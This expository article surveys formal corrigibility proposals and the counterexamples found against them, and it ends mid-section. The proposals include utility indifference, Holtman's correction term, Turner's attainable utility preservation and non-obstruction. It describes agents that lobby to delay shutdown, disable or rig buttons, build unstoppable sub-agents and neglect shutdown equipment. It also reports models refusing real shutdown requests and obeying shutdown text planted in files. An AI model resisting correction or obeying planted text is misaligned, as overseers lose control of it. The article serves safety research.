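# Proposed corrigibility formulas and the counterexamples found against them

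## What a corrigibility formula has to capture

Corrigibility is the property of letting people correct, redirect or shut down an AI system without resisting or manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea to AI safety research in *Corrigibility* (2015) because they were concerned that a capable AI with mistaken goals would have reason to stop its makers from fixing the mistake. The principal is the person or group who should keep the power to correct the AI.

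Between 2019 and 2025, several researchers tried to define corrigibility mathematically. Each proposed a formula that takes a description of an AI's behavior and returns a score, with a higher score meant to indicate more corrigibility. For formula after formula, the author or a critic then found behavior that scored well but that nobody would want to call corrigible.

Present-day systems are only imperfectly corrigible. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks and observed how seven models responded. Each model had a tool for checking that the request really came from its operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models carried on, postponed or refused in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4% on a second and 3.6% on a third. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, and no model complied in every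 scenario. Some carried on even after the check had confirmed the request, citing unfinished work. These rates are low, but the theory is mostly about more capable agents that could disable an off-switch or talk people out of using it.

### An AI with a shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley reduces the difficulty to a choice among three actions. An AI with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

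We need three terms to work out what the AI will do. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet, such as "leave the button alone, finish the task, and stop if someone presses it." A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, such as 10 for a finished task and 0 for a shutdown. Expected value is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, so an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected value of 5.

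Suppose the operators will press the button with probability 0.5 if the AI leaves it alone, 0.1 if the AI works to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it works to cause one. Interfering in either direction takes some effort, which lowers the value of the finished task from 10 to 9. The expected value of each action then depends on the utility that the designers attach to shutdown:

| Utility of shutdown | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
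|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

In the first row the AI interferes to keep itself running because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, not because it has a survival instinct. The obvious repair is to reward the AI for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, as in the last row, the AI's best action is to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. Even when an action otherwise lowers the agent's expected utility, the agent prefers it if it makes a press less likely and the shutdown reward is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the reward is high enough.

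In this example the safe payoffs run from 7.75 to 10.25. If the agent lost nothing by interfering, the only safe payoff would be exactly 10. The designers would have to know that figure in advance and keep it up to date, because an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery gains a reason to stay switched on.

An AI that seeks shutdown can be dangerous if it cannot reach the button itself, because it can do something alarming enough that the operators press it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows another problem in a small game where the AI has the right reward function 90% of the time and one with a sign error the other 10%. A large reward for shutdown stops the faulty AI but also stops the working one, so the game earns nothing. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless defends the approach as a kind of tripwire, because an AI that learned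 to escape human control would use the ability to switch itself off, and one with access to its own button would just press it. That defense depends on the AI having access to the button, and the manipulation worry arises when it doesn't.

Shutdown is only the crudest correction. Programmers may also try to replace an agent's utility function. An agent that maximizes its current function will judge the replacement by that function, and will usually give a low rating to a future in which it pursues something else. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers intended the other function all along.

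### The conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible AI:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible in turn.

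The first condition is weak without the others. An AI could obey every press of the button and still escape correction by persuading the programmers that nothing is wrong, or by letting the button's wiring decay. It could also start a second system that carries on its work and has no button.

For the button case, Soares and colleagues give a more exact list of five requirements on a utility function. It must favor shutdown after a press, give no incentive to prevent a press, give no incentive to cause one, favor building other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise lead the AI to pursue its normal task. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, since an AI that never did anything would not resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025)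 proves that no single reward function can do so across a certain class of environments.

Not everyone works with the full list. Thornley studies "shutdownable" agents, a narrower notion that leaves out repairing the button, accepting modifications and keeping successors in line. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), asking only that an agent shut down on request, not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The first two demands apply only where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad treats deception, repair and preservation as beyond his scope, without calling those demands mistaken. He rejects the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an AI whose actions would end in catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it.

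The short list suits his question of whether the difficulty of shutdown supports arguments for existential risk. It would be inadequate as a specification for an AI that people intend to keep correcting for years, because much of the danger there comes from deception and successor systems. His point about causing shutdown still applies to such an AI. It could bring about a button press through manipulation or through an honest warning, and a rule based only on the probability of a press cannot distinguish the two.

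Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown-button calculation shows as much as its proponents think, because it leaves out the request itself. When a person asks an AI to stop, the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous, so an agent that gives weight to human preferences should value shutdown more than it did before. Assuming that the agent would be badly confused about those preferences, or indifferent to them, adds a premise that needs its own defense.

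Carey's game supports that premise, at least as a precaution. The AI in the game does treat human instructions as evidence about what the human values, but because of the sign error it misreads that evidence and ignores the order to shut down. In 5% of cases this happens at the worst moment and loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, while the most the game can ever yield is 2, so no strategy open to the human makes it worth playing. Learning from requests works when the AI's model of human values is roughly right, but people want a shutdown button mainly for when it isn't.

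### Indifference, interventions and baselines

The oldest proposal for removing the incentive is utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that counts its own destruction as exactly as good as the alternative, so that it has no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues adapted this to the button. Let N be the utility function for the normal task and S the one for shutdown. If nobody presses, the agent receives N. If someone presses, it receives S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

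f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E stands for expected value. The correction adds whatever the agent expected to gain by staying on and subtracts whatever it expected to gain by shutting down, so the agent will not accept even the smallest loss to change the chance of a press. But the correction also makes up for damage to the shutdown itself. If the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button, because f offsets any loss in S. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of a utility function. A second failure arises when a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent values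 its actions as if no press will occur, and with the arm in place no press means heads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) collected several indifference methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, and hoped for work that would go beyond indifference to agents that actively help people correct them.

The coin trick depends on confusing learning that the button is unpressed with making it so. An intervention, written do(), sets a variable directly in a causal model, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. With the arm built, learning that nobody pressed the button makes heads certain. Under do(no press), the coin keeps its even odds, the arm is worth 5, and building it gains nothing. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might repair this second failure. They considered the machinery problem harder because the refund is central to the whole technique.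 Interventions also have a problem, according to Arbital: an agent that cuts the real link between the button and the rest of the world may assign the actual world a probability close to zero.

Many formulas also need a baseline, a comparison case for measuring the AI's effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot at a concert hall that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Human staff check only one guest in a hundred, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. The fix is to base the drink reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards, because the robot can't change that by what it does at the door.

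The baseline there is "always check." Another common baseline is the null policy, under which the AI takes no action. If the button would work with probability 0.9 when the AI does nothing and 0.6 after the AI carries out its plan, a formula with this baseline can penalize the plan by 0.3. The AI need not be able to follow the null policy. Nayebi's framework, for example, uses inaction only as a reference point in the calculation.

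### Two kinds of counterexample

A counterexample is a policy or situation in which the score clearly does not match the intended property. A harmful policy may score high, or a good policy may score low. Here, "harmful" means that the policy damages the principal's ability to correct the AI, not necessarily that it makes the world worse overall. Nayebi shows that some corrigible policies do net harm and some beneficial ones are incorrigible.

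The coin-toss arm is a harmful policy with a high score. A more ordinary case comes from runs in which Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check who had sent a request. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop for 4.0% of genuine requests and Fable 5 for 23.0%, so a score that counted only stops would put Gemini well ahead. But when the researchers hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the models read during their work, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. Such a score therefore partly rewards obedience to anyone who can plant text where the model will read it.

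It is also easy to construct good policies that score low. A formula that penalizes every action that raises the chance of a button press will penalize an AI for reporting a dangerous fault in itself. One that penalizes any departure from the null policy, good or bad, will penalize an AI for repairing a broken button, even though such repair is the third condition in the 2015 paper.

How much each kind of error matters depends on whether the formula is used as a measure of how corrigible a policy is or as an objective for the AI to maximize. Suppose a formula ranks 999 out of 1,000 policies sensibly but gives the top score to the last one, which disables the shutdown button. An evaluator using the formula as a measure might never come across that policy, but an AI maximizing the formula would always select it. Giving a good policy a low score does less damage. An evaluator would wrongly flag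 the policy, and a maximizer would pass it over, which is tolerable as long as some other good policy still gets the top score.

The same reasoning is also an argument against patching an objective with penalties. If an agent would benefit from its programmers holding a false belief, a penalty for deception doesn't remove that benefit, so the agent has an incentive to find a way of influencing their beliefs that the formula doesn't count as deception. Soares and colleagues consider a system that runs such a search badly designed, even if its makers are confident that the search will fail.

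## A correction term that makes the agent indifferent to being changed (Holtman, 2019)

The alternative to penalizing interference is to make it worthless to the agent. Utility indifference tries to do this by adding a correction term that makes up for any utility the agent would lose from a button press, but the 2015 version left an agent that would let its shutdown machinery fail and would rig the button to win a coin toss. Koen Holtman tried to repair the method in 2019. The revised version of that work, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), keeps the correction term but changes how the agent calculates it, and tests the result in a simulated car factory.

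### The car factory

In each time step, the factory's agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People prefer petrol cars at first, but after the sixth step they decide petrol production should end and press a button to correct the agent. The agent's reward function gives 2 points for each petrol car before the press and takes away 2 points for each one after it, while an electric car always earns 1 point. The agent's utility function is the sum of these rewards over time, with each step counting for 90% of the one before.

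The agent can also lobby by building one fewer car in a step, which lets it influence the public debate and move the button press earlier or later. Without a correction term, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power, and when that power was high enough, the button was never pressed during the factory's 25 steps.

Earlier models kept the reward function outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman puts it inside that world. When his agent plans, it predicts what its future self will do under whatever reward function that future self has, but it scores the outcome with its current one. The agent therefore has the usual incentive to resist reprogramming, known as utility preservation. Holtman gets around this by writing a single function that contains the goals before the stop button is pressed, the goals after it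 is pressed and the switch between them, so an agent that preserves the function also preserves the switch.

### How the term closes the gap

Call the reward function for normal work R_N and the one for after the press R_S. Let V_N(x) be the total that an agent running only on R_N would expect to earn from the state of the world x, and V_S(x) the same for R_S. The full agent receives R_N before the press and R_S after it. In the first step after the press it also receives a one-time correction:

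f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Suppose for simplicity that the factory runs forever. Petrol cars bring in 20 points per step, and with the discount this adds up to 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 200. Electric cars bring in 10 points per step, for a discounted total of 100. A press therefore lowers the agent's total by 100 points, and f adds exactly 100 back.

| When the press comes | Total without f | Total with f |
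|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 200 |
| After one step | 110 | 200 |
| After six steps | 147 | 200 |
| Never | 200 | 200 |

Without f, delaying the press by one step gains 10 points, while a lobbying action loses only 2, because the agent builds one fewer petrol car. With f, the delay gains nothing, so lobbying lowers the total to 198. Lobbying for an earlier press doesn't help either. After the press, the agent can't change the amount f adds, so it does best by building electric cars.

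Designers could also get this balance by tuning the rewards in advance. In one set of simulations, lobbying disappeared when an electric car was worth exactly 2 points after the button press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. With f, the agent calculates the right amount itself when the button is pressed.

The 2015 correction depended on the agent's action before the press, whereas Holtman's depends on the state of the world at the press. He compared the two on a version of the coin toss with the button-pressing arm, where the agent gambles for twenty cars or none. An agent with the 2015 correction took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent declined at 40% and accepted at 60%, as it should if it cares only about cars. It still built the arm, though, because building it took no resources and a press made no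 difference to the agent. Holtman says this violates the requirement not to cause a press, and would prevent it by making sure that such arms take resources to build.

### What the proof covers

Holtman proves that before the press, the agent takes exactly the actions that an agent running on R_N would take, and after the press exactly those of an agent running on R_S. The main step is the one in the table. At the moment of the press the agent's expected total equals V_N(x), so in planning up to that point it can treat the press as if it would never happen. The proof needs three assumptions:

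1. Whichever of the functions it runs on, the agent always has a best action that leaves that function intact.
2. Each reward function gives the same score regardless of which function the agent is running on.
3. The rest of the world behaves the same regardless of which function is inside the agent's computer.

Holtman restricts the method to "non-hostile universes", and thinks some version of this restriction is unavoidable. One of his examples of hostility is a weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, which no agent could survive with its goals intact. Another is a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the cat had to offer about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large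 penalty would devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it with a barely credible threat.

The theorem establishes only two of the five requirements from 2015, that the agent shuts down after a press and that it otherwise does its normal work. For the rest, Holtman relies on argument and engineering. The simulated agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so happened to raise car production by 1% for one step, and did neither when it lowered production by 1%. Builders would therefore have to ensure that the agent loses more than it gains by tampering. Holtman suggests a button that works in reverse, where a remote center keeps sending cryptographically signed permission to continue and the agent treats a missing signal as a press.

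An agent that acts as if the press will never happen can also waste effort. In one simulation, just before the press, the agent stopped production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps granting subsidies under a failed policy until the day the rules change. He considers this blindness useful because officials who ignore a coming change of policy don't spend their budget fighting it.

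### Protecting the layer and exploiting it

The agent protects R_S even though it plans as if no press will come. Suppose it could rewrite R_S so that petrol cars earn 2 points after the press. Its future self would then go on building petrol cars, which earn −20 per step under the original R_S, or −200 in total. The correction would still be 200 − 100 = 100, because the agent calculates V_S as if R_S were intact. The total at the press would therefore be −100 instead of 200, so the agent leaves R_S alone as long as a press is possible. Holtman proves this in general, and in his simulations the agent accepted only edits that would not change its behavior.

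The correction does not protect the equipment that R_S needs. If the electric assembly line breaks, V_S(x) falls and f rises to match, so the agent loses nothing by letting it break. The same fault let the agent in the 2015 paper neglect its heavy machinery. Holtman's agent would not give up one car to prevent the breakdown. After the button press, it built electric cars for three steps until the line failed, then stood idle. Holtman added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain what it needs for shutdown, and a penalty of 10,000 points whenever an agent running on R_S could expect to earn less than 5. The agent then gave up some production to make the repair. The penalty secures only a minimum, because 5 points is low compared with the 100 that a working line earns.

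The same penalty partly helps with delegation. It made the agent choose a stoppable version of a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent, when it had previously been indifferent to whether the line could be stopped. But if the sub-agent builds only petrol engines, R_S registers no loss, because it counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to want control over their sub-agents anyway, since their own plans may change, and his claim that the design meets the fourth requirement relies on this expectation. In the follow-up paper, he describes the mathematics of sub-agents as largely open and notes that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations.

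While trying to remove the third assumption, Holtman found another failure, which he calls virtual self-sabotage. Suppose the agent builds a device that halves electric car production whenever it detects R_S in the agent's computer. The real agent runs on the combined function, so the device never goes off. But it goes off in the imagined future used to calculate V_S, so V_S drops from 100 to 50. This raises the correction to 150 and the value of a press from 200 points to 250. In the simulation, the agent built such a device and then lobbied for an early press. Holtman fixed this by calculating both imagined futures with the combined function still in the computer, so there is no R_S for the device to detect. The improved agent no longer needs the second and third assumptions, but it still needs a version of the first.

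If an attacker changes the reward function, the theorem no longer applies. An agent that foresees a successful attack has an incentive to set its successor up to score well on the original function, and in some of the cat simulations it lobbied beforehand for this reason. Holtman finds the incentive encouraging, but he leaves open whether an attacker could exploit it and whether extra penalties would make the agent fail more gracefully.

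### The lobbying that remains

The follow-up replaces the button with an input terminal, where authorized people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. At each upload the agent receives V_old(x) − V_new(x), which again makes it indifferent to the change. In the original factory simulation, this removed all lobbying. Holtman then made the simulated people slightly more realistic. If they upload a new function and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude after three steps that something has broken, attack the factory and disable its petrol equipment.

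The real agent obeys every upload, so the attack never happens. But V_old is calculated for an imagined future in which the agent ignores the upload and the people do attack. This lowers V_old, so the correction term no longer makes up for what the agent could gain by building petrol cars a little longer before an upload, and the agent again has a reason to delay. The agent lobbied when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8. At 1.0 and above it did not, since an agent with that much influence could hold off the imagined attack for longer. Holtman takes this as a sign that the layer becomes more robust as agents become more powerful, but one toy world with one way of lobbying is weak evidence for that.

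Holtman also says it is unclear whether this incentive can ever be fully suppressed in practice. He accepts the limitation because he sees no way to build a manipulation sensor that has no loopholes, and because his layer needs only signals that engineers already know how to supply.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) rebuilds the terminal agent in a form that is easier to inspect. The agent finds the best action in an imagined planning world, where the current reward function stays in force no matter what anyone uploads, and then takes that action in the real world. It behaves exactly as the 2020 agent does, but a diagram of the planning world shows directly that future uploads don't affect its reward.

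The correction term leaves other incentives in place. An agent built to make paperclips might consider threatening people until they help it, and the threat would work better if the agent blocked the stop button first. The agent is also indifferent only to the signal from the button's terminal, so it could still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. To discourage this, Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a more accessible source of metal nearby.

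### Turner's objection

In 2021, Holtman said his 2019 design provably met more of the 2015 requirements than earlier designs had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, warned readers not to take such large claims at face value. Alex Turner, who had developed a formal theory of power-seeking in AI, agreed with Yudkowsky after reading about six pages, and he and Holtman debated the matter online.

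Turner mainly objected that Holtman had proved a formal property and called it corrigibility. The property concerns an agent with a known model of the world, in which the designer can point to the event "button pressed." Turner argued that nobody knows how to point to such events reliably in the model that an advanced AI learns for itself. He asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button would distinguish people pressing it from a rock falling on it. He considered indifference to the button necessary for corrigibility but not sufficient. He cared about corrigibility as a way of thinking, in which an AI recognizes that its motives may be flawed beyond repair and therefore defers to people. He also objected to the word "superintelligent" for a program that computes the best policy in a toy world.

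Holtman agreed that his result was about a formal property and said mathematical papers routinely use a word in this way. Five of his six requirements came from the 2015 paper, and his abstract mentions the restriction to non-hostile universes. He wanted any button press to stop the agent, even one caused by the rock, because he didn't trust a learned classifier to recognize human presses in every emergency. An occasional accidental stop seemed acceptable to him. He said he was offering a way to lower risk, and that no one could offer a guarantee that worked in all circumstances. He advised against building an AI that rebuilds its whole reasoning system.

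Turner did not challenge the proofs, and nothing in the exchange counts against them. Holtman's reply also answers the rock example, at least for an emergency stop, where a false alarm does little harm. But it does not show that the formal property amounts to corrigibility in the ordinary sense. The best evidence that the two differ is Holtman's own second factory example, where the agent is provably indifferent to what comes out of the terminal but still lobbies the people who use it.

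## Preserving what people could achieve across many goals (Turner, 2019–2020)

Turner objected that Holtman's design requires someone to point to the event "button pressed" inside the AI's model of the world. His earlier work avoids that step by using attainable utility, which is how well someone could achieve a given goal if they tried. An AI that wrecks a factory lowers attainable utility for nearly every goal that involves the factory, and an AI that seizes the factory lowers it for everyone else. A formula that tracks attainable utility might detect both without a list of things the AI must leave alone.

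Turner applied the idea first to what the AI itself could achieve and then, in 2020, to what people could achieve with the AI switched on.

### A penalty on changes in ability

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes AI design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. Correcting the reward function is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment needed to pursue the right goal. The designers can't specify that goal in advance because they don't know it yet. But different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint on a factory floor, for example, gets in the way of many plans, including ones nobody has thought of. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue a set of arbitrary auxiliary goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue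 the right one too.

They call the method Attainable Utility Preservation, or AUP. An agent that takes action a in situation s receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the main task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i, meaning the total reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

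Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals and could earn 10 points on each if it waited. A shortcut through some machinery would change these figures to 10, 8 and 3. The changes add up to 9, which is 30% of the original 30, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.2. The agent will take the shortcut only if the gain on its main task is larger than this penalty.

Turner and his co-authors tried the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that the reward function doesn't penalize. They generated each auxiliary goal by giving every state of the world a random number between 0 and 1. These goals contain no information about what the designers want, yet as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious.

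### Why the agent accepts shutdown

One of the grids, called Correction, tests shutdown. The agent will be shut off in two steps, too soon to reach its goal, unless it disables the off-switch. The best outcome is therefore that it fails at its task. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent disables the switch, but the full AUP agent doesn't, even though its formula has no term for the switch.

An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so its attainable utility is zero for nearly every auxiliary goal. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises all of these values, and the formula penalizes the increase. When Turner and colleagues penalized only decreases, the agent disabled the switch. Penalizing changes in both directions also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when it would otherwise stay on, since that lowers the values.

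The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, with each step counting for 99.6% of the one before. Disabling the switch now secures 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it secures 249. A one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of 1, although the real choice is between 250 points and none. The simplest version of AUP used this one-step comparison and disabled the switch. The full version compares acting and then waiting until step nine with waiting the whole time, and by step nine the agent is on in the first case and off in the second.

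With λ at 0.67, the outcome depends on how far ahead the comparison looks. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, which reduces all the auxiliary values to zero and brings a penalty of 0.67, leaving 0.33. If the comparison looks further than one step ahead, disabling the switch adds a penalty of roughly another 0.67, so the agent would lose points by disabling it and going to the goal. If it looks only one step ahead, disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, and the agent gains about 0.33. The one-step agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it would never finish a level by reaching its goal.

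The choice of baseline caused other failures. An agent that compared its actions with never having acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. One that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet that was already moving when the level began. The full version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, passed all five levels.

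### The limits of the shutdown result

Turner says that AUP encourages an agent to permit shutdown only when doing nothing would lead to shutdown almost at once, which is a somewhat narrow range of situations. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes and the comparison covers only the next few seconds, the agent faces almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown. AUP agents also don't necessarily avoid manipulating people if doing so gains them no power. Like any formula that penalizes causing a shutdown, AUP also penalizes an AI for reporting a serious fault in itself.

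Even so, Turner thought AUP had one important advantage over an ordinary reward function. If an agent's reward depends on whether it ends up in place A, B or C, and people will reprogram it to go to A unless it prevents them, it has a reason to resist whenever B or C would give it more reward than A. The same reasoning applies if people would send it to B or C instead. A fixed reward for places that never gives the agent a reason to resist must therefore rate all three equally, which leaves the agent without a task. AUP avoids this problem because its penalty depends on what would happen by default, so it penalizes the agent for escaping a correction, whichever place people would have sent it to.

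Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, found that an agent could get around the penalty by delegating. In his example, a robot in a long corridor earns a reward for pressing a blue button. Alcoves along the wall would give it the permanent ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which the robot can do only by teleporting. Any move toward or away from an alcove changes the robot's attainable utility for this goal, so with a heavy enough penalty it zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and never gains the ability to teleport.

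Armstrong then gives the robot the materials to build a second one. Building it incurs no penalty, because the builder stays two moves from an alcove throughout. The builder then stands still forever, which also incurs no penalty, while the second robot goes straight to an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The second robot's actions aren't penalized because the formula counts only what the first robot could achieve.

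Turner called this the main open challenge for measures of impact. He revised the penalty to penalize only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal, reasoning that an agent would have little use for a successor that didn't increase that ability. The revised agent permitted shutdown in Correction whenever λ was above 0.125. Armstrong answered with a successor whose behavior depends on when it is finished. If the builder finishes it on time, it holds the builder back for one turn and then pursues the main goal. If the builder pauses for a turn, the successor starts a turn late but doesn't hold the builder back. Either way, pursuit of the main goal begins at the same time, so continuing to build never appears to improve the builder's ability to achieve that goal compared with doing nothing, and the penalty stays at zero.

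Turner expected that a better design could fix this too. But by the time he finished his doctorate in 2022, he considered AUP pointless for aligning advanced AI. Nayebi's framework uses a version of AUP as the low-impact part of a ranked set of safety scores.

### From the AI's abilities to people's

AUP protects the principal only indirectly, because it measures what the AI can do. In 2020, Turner proposed a condition on what people can do. Take a set S of goals that a person might have. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every goal P in S,

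V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P(on) is the person's attainable utility for P with the AI switched on, and V_P(off) is the same with the AI off. Switching on the AI must not make the person worse off, whichever of these goals they have.

To work out either side, we need to know what a person with goal P would do. Turner uses a function called pol, which takes a goal and returns the person's policy for it. If P is "paint the walls blue," pol(P) is the person's best plan for getting blue walls. The AI has a single policy, which can't depend directly on P as the person's policy does, because the AI doesn't know the person's goal. So an AI can protect many goals by leaving the person enough control to pursue whichever one they have.

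Turner illustrates this with a small game. If the AI stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. Suppose a dog lover values dogs at 10 and everything else at 0, and a donut lover does the same for donuts. With the AI off, both can get 10. If the AI's policy is to choose pancakes, both get 0. If it chooses dogs, the donut lover gets 0. Every choice the AI could make obstructs at least one of them, but an AI that handed the decision back to the person would obstruct neither.

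The function pol also lets Turner deal with manipulation without defining it. He imagines asking an AI to help him buy shoes. If he ends up with blue shoes no matter what he originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated him, and it has kept him from satisfying most of the preferences he might have had. For this to work, pol has to describe how real people respond to persuasion, and nobody knows how to write that description.

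Whether an AI meets the condition also depends on how capable people are. An AI that turns everything into paperclips would obstruct almost any human goal, but it might not obstruct people who were far more intelligent than it. S must also exclude some goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI, because every AI obstructs that one.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) proved that their version of non-obstruction is equivalent to obeying shutdown requests and keeping the human vigilant.

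### Passing without being correctable

Turner saw corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction, but noted that an AI can have either property without the other. An AI might hide, compensate people for the little energy it uses, and destroy itself once they have built a friendly AI. Nobody could correct it, but it would not reduce what people could achieve, so it would be non-obstructive. An AI that accepted every correction might still obstruct people by acting too fast for anyone to correct it in time.

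Turner was comfortable with these verdicts because he cared about whether people could still get what they wanted. He still recommended building AI that people can correct, because it would be hard to know in advance that an uncorrectable one was harmless. But if we use the condition to define corrigibility, the hidden AI is a clear counterexample.

Two other cases arise because the condition depends on what actually happens, regardless of what the AI is trying to do. Suppose that switching on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events. V_P(on) falls sharply for nearly every goal, so the AI counts as obstructive even though it never resisted anyone. Conversely, if another, unfriendly AI is about to kill everyone anyway, V_P(off) might be 0 for every goal, and an AI that kills everyone first would pass because 0 ≥ 0.

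A commenter raised a related problem with the baseline. If the AI stayed off, its makers might switch on another one like it, and then a third if that failed, so the baseline would depend on a long series of hypothetical AIs. Turner answered by interpreting "off" as what the designers could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. This removes the series of replacements and most doomed baselines. But if the same limit applies with the AI on, an AI that behaves well for a month and then takes over also passes.

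### Collman's objection

Joe Collman, who had given Turner comments on the idea, doubted that people should want the condition at all. It allows an AI to improve someone's prospects for one goal only if it doesn't worsen them for any other. Suppose S contains three goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 when the AI is off:

| Effect of the AI | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
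| None (baseline) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Passes |
| Small gain for one goal | 11 | 10 | 10 | Passes |
| Small loss for one, large gains for two | 9 | 20 | 20 | Fails |

A person who didn't yet know which of the three goals was theirs, and thought them equally likely, would expect 16.3 from the last option and 10.3 from the one above it. Later formulas that average a person's power over sampled values would also rank the last option higher. Collman first suggested maximizing the total over a well-chosen set of goals, but then decided this missed the point because it looked nothing like corrigibility.

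He was more worried about uneven baselines. Even without this AI, people may become very good at reshaping the world and then hurry toward the wrong goal. In his example, people are mistakenly heading for a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, and attainable utility is 100 for that goal and 10 for each of two others. An AI that persuaded them to stop and think might change these values to 90, 80 and 80. The condition forbids this because the first value falls, but it permits 100, 15 and 15. To keep the 100 available, the AI might have to lock in the hairstyles before people could change their minds, even if it knew they would regret it.

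The condition can also stop the AI from sharing useful information. Suppose people can't yet tell goals P and Q apart, and their current plan gives 100 to someone whose real goal is Q but only 40 to someone whose real goal is P. The AI knows another plan that gives 99 for Q and 90 for P. If it explained the difference, people would switch plans and V_Q would fall by 1, so the condition forbids the explanation.

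Collman considered changing the baseline to what people could achieve with the AI off if they knew everything the AI knows. The AI would then have no reason to hide information to protect its score. But he concluded that this would cause other serious problems, because the AI could satisfy the condition with plans that work for people with all that knowledge but are disastrous for everyone else.

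Turner agreed that the condition would lock in peaks like the hairstyle utopia, but he didn't expect the baseline to have many of them. He thought people could find reasonable ways to pursue a wide range of goals, and that an AI could help even people with opposite goals by giving them a lot of money and shutting itself off. Collman replied that this depends on how good pol is. If someone's software contains a hidden error that drops a minus sign, they may be working toward the opposite of what they want, in which case giving them money makes things worse.

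### The 98% margin

After discussing it, the two agreed that there was a problem, and Turner suggested a small margin. The AI would have to preserve at least 98% of the baseline for every goal:

V_P(on) ≥ 0.98 × V_P(off)

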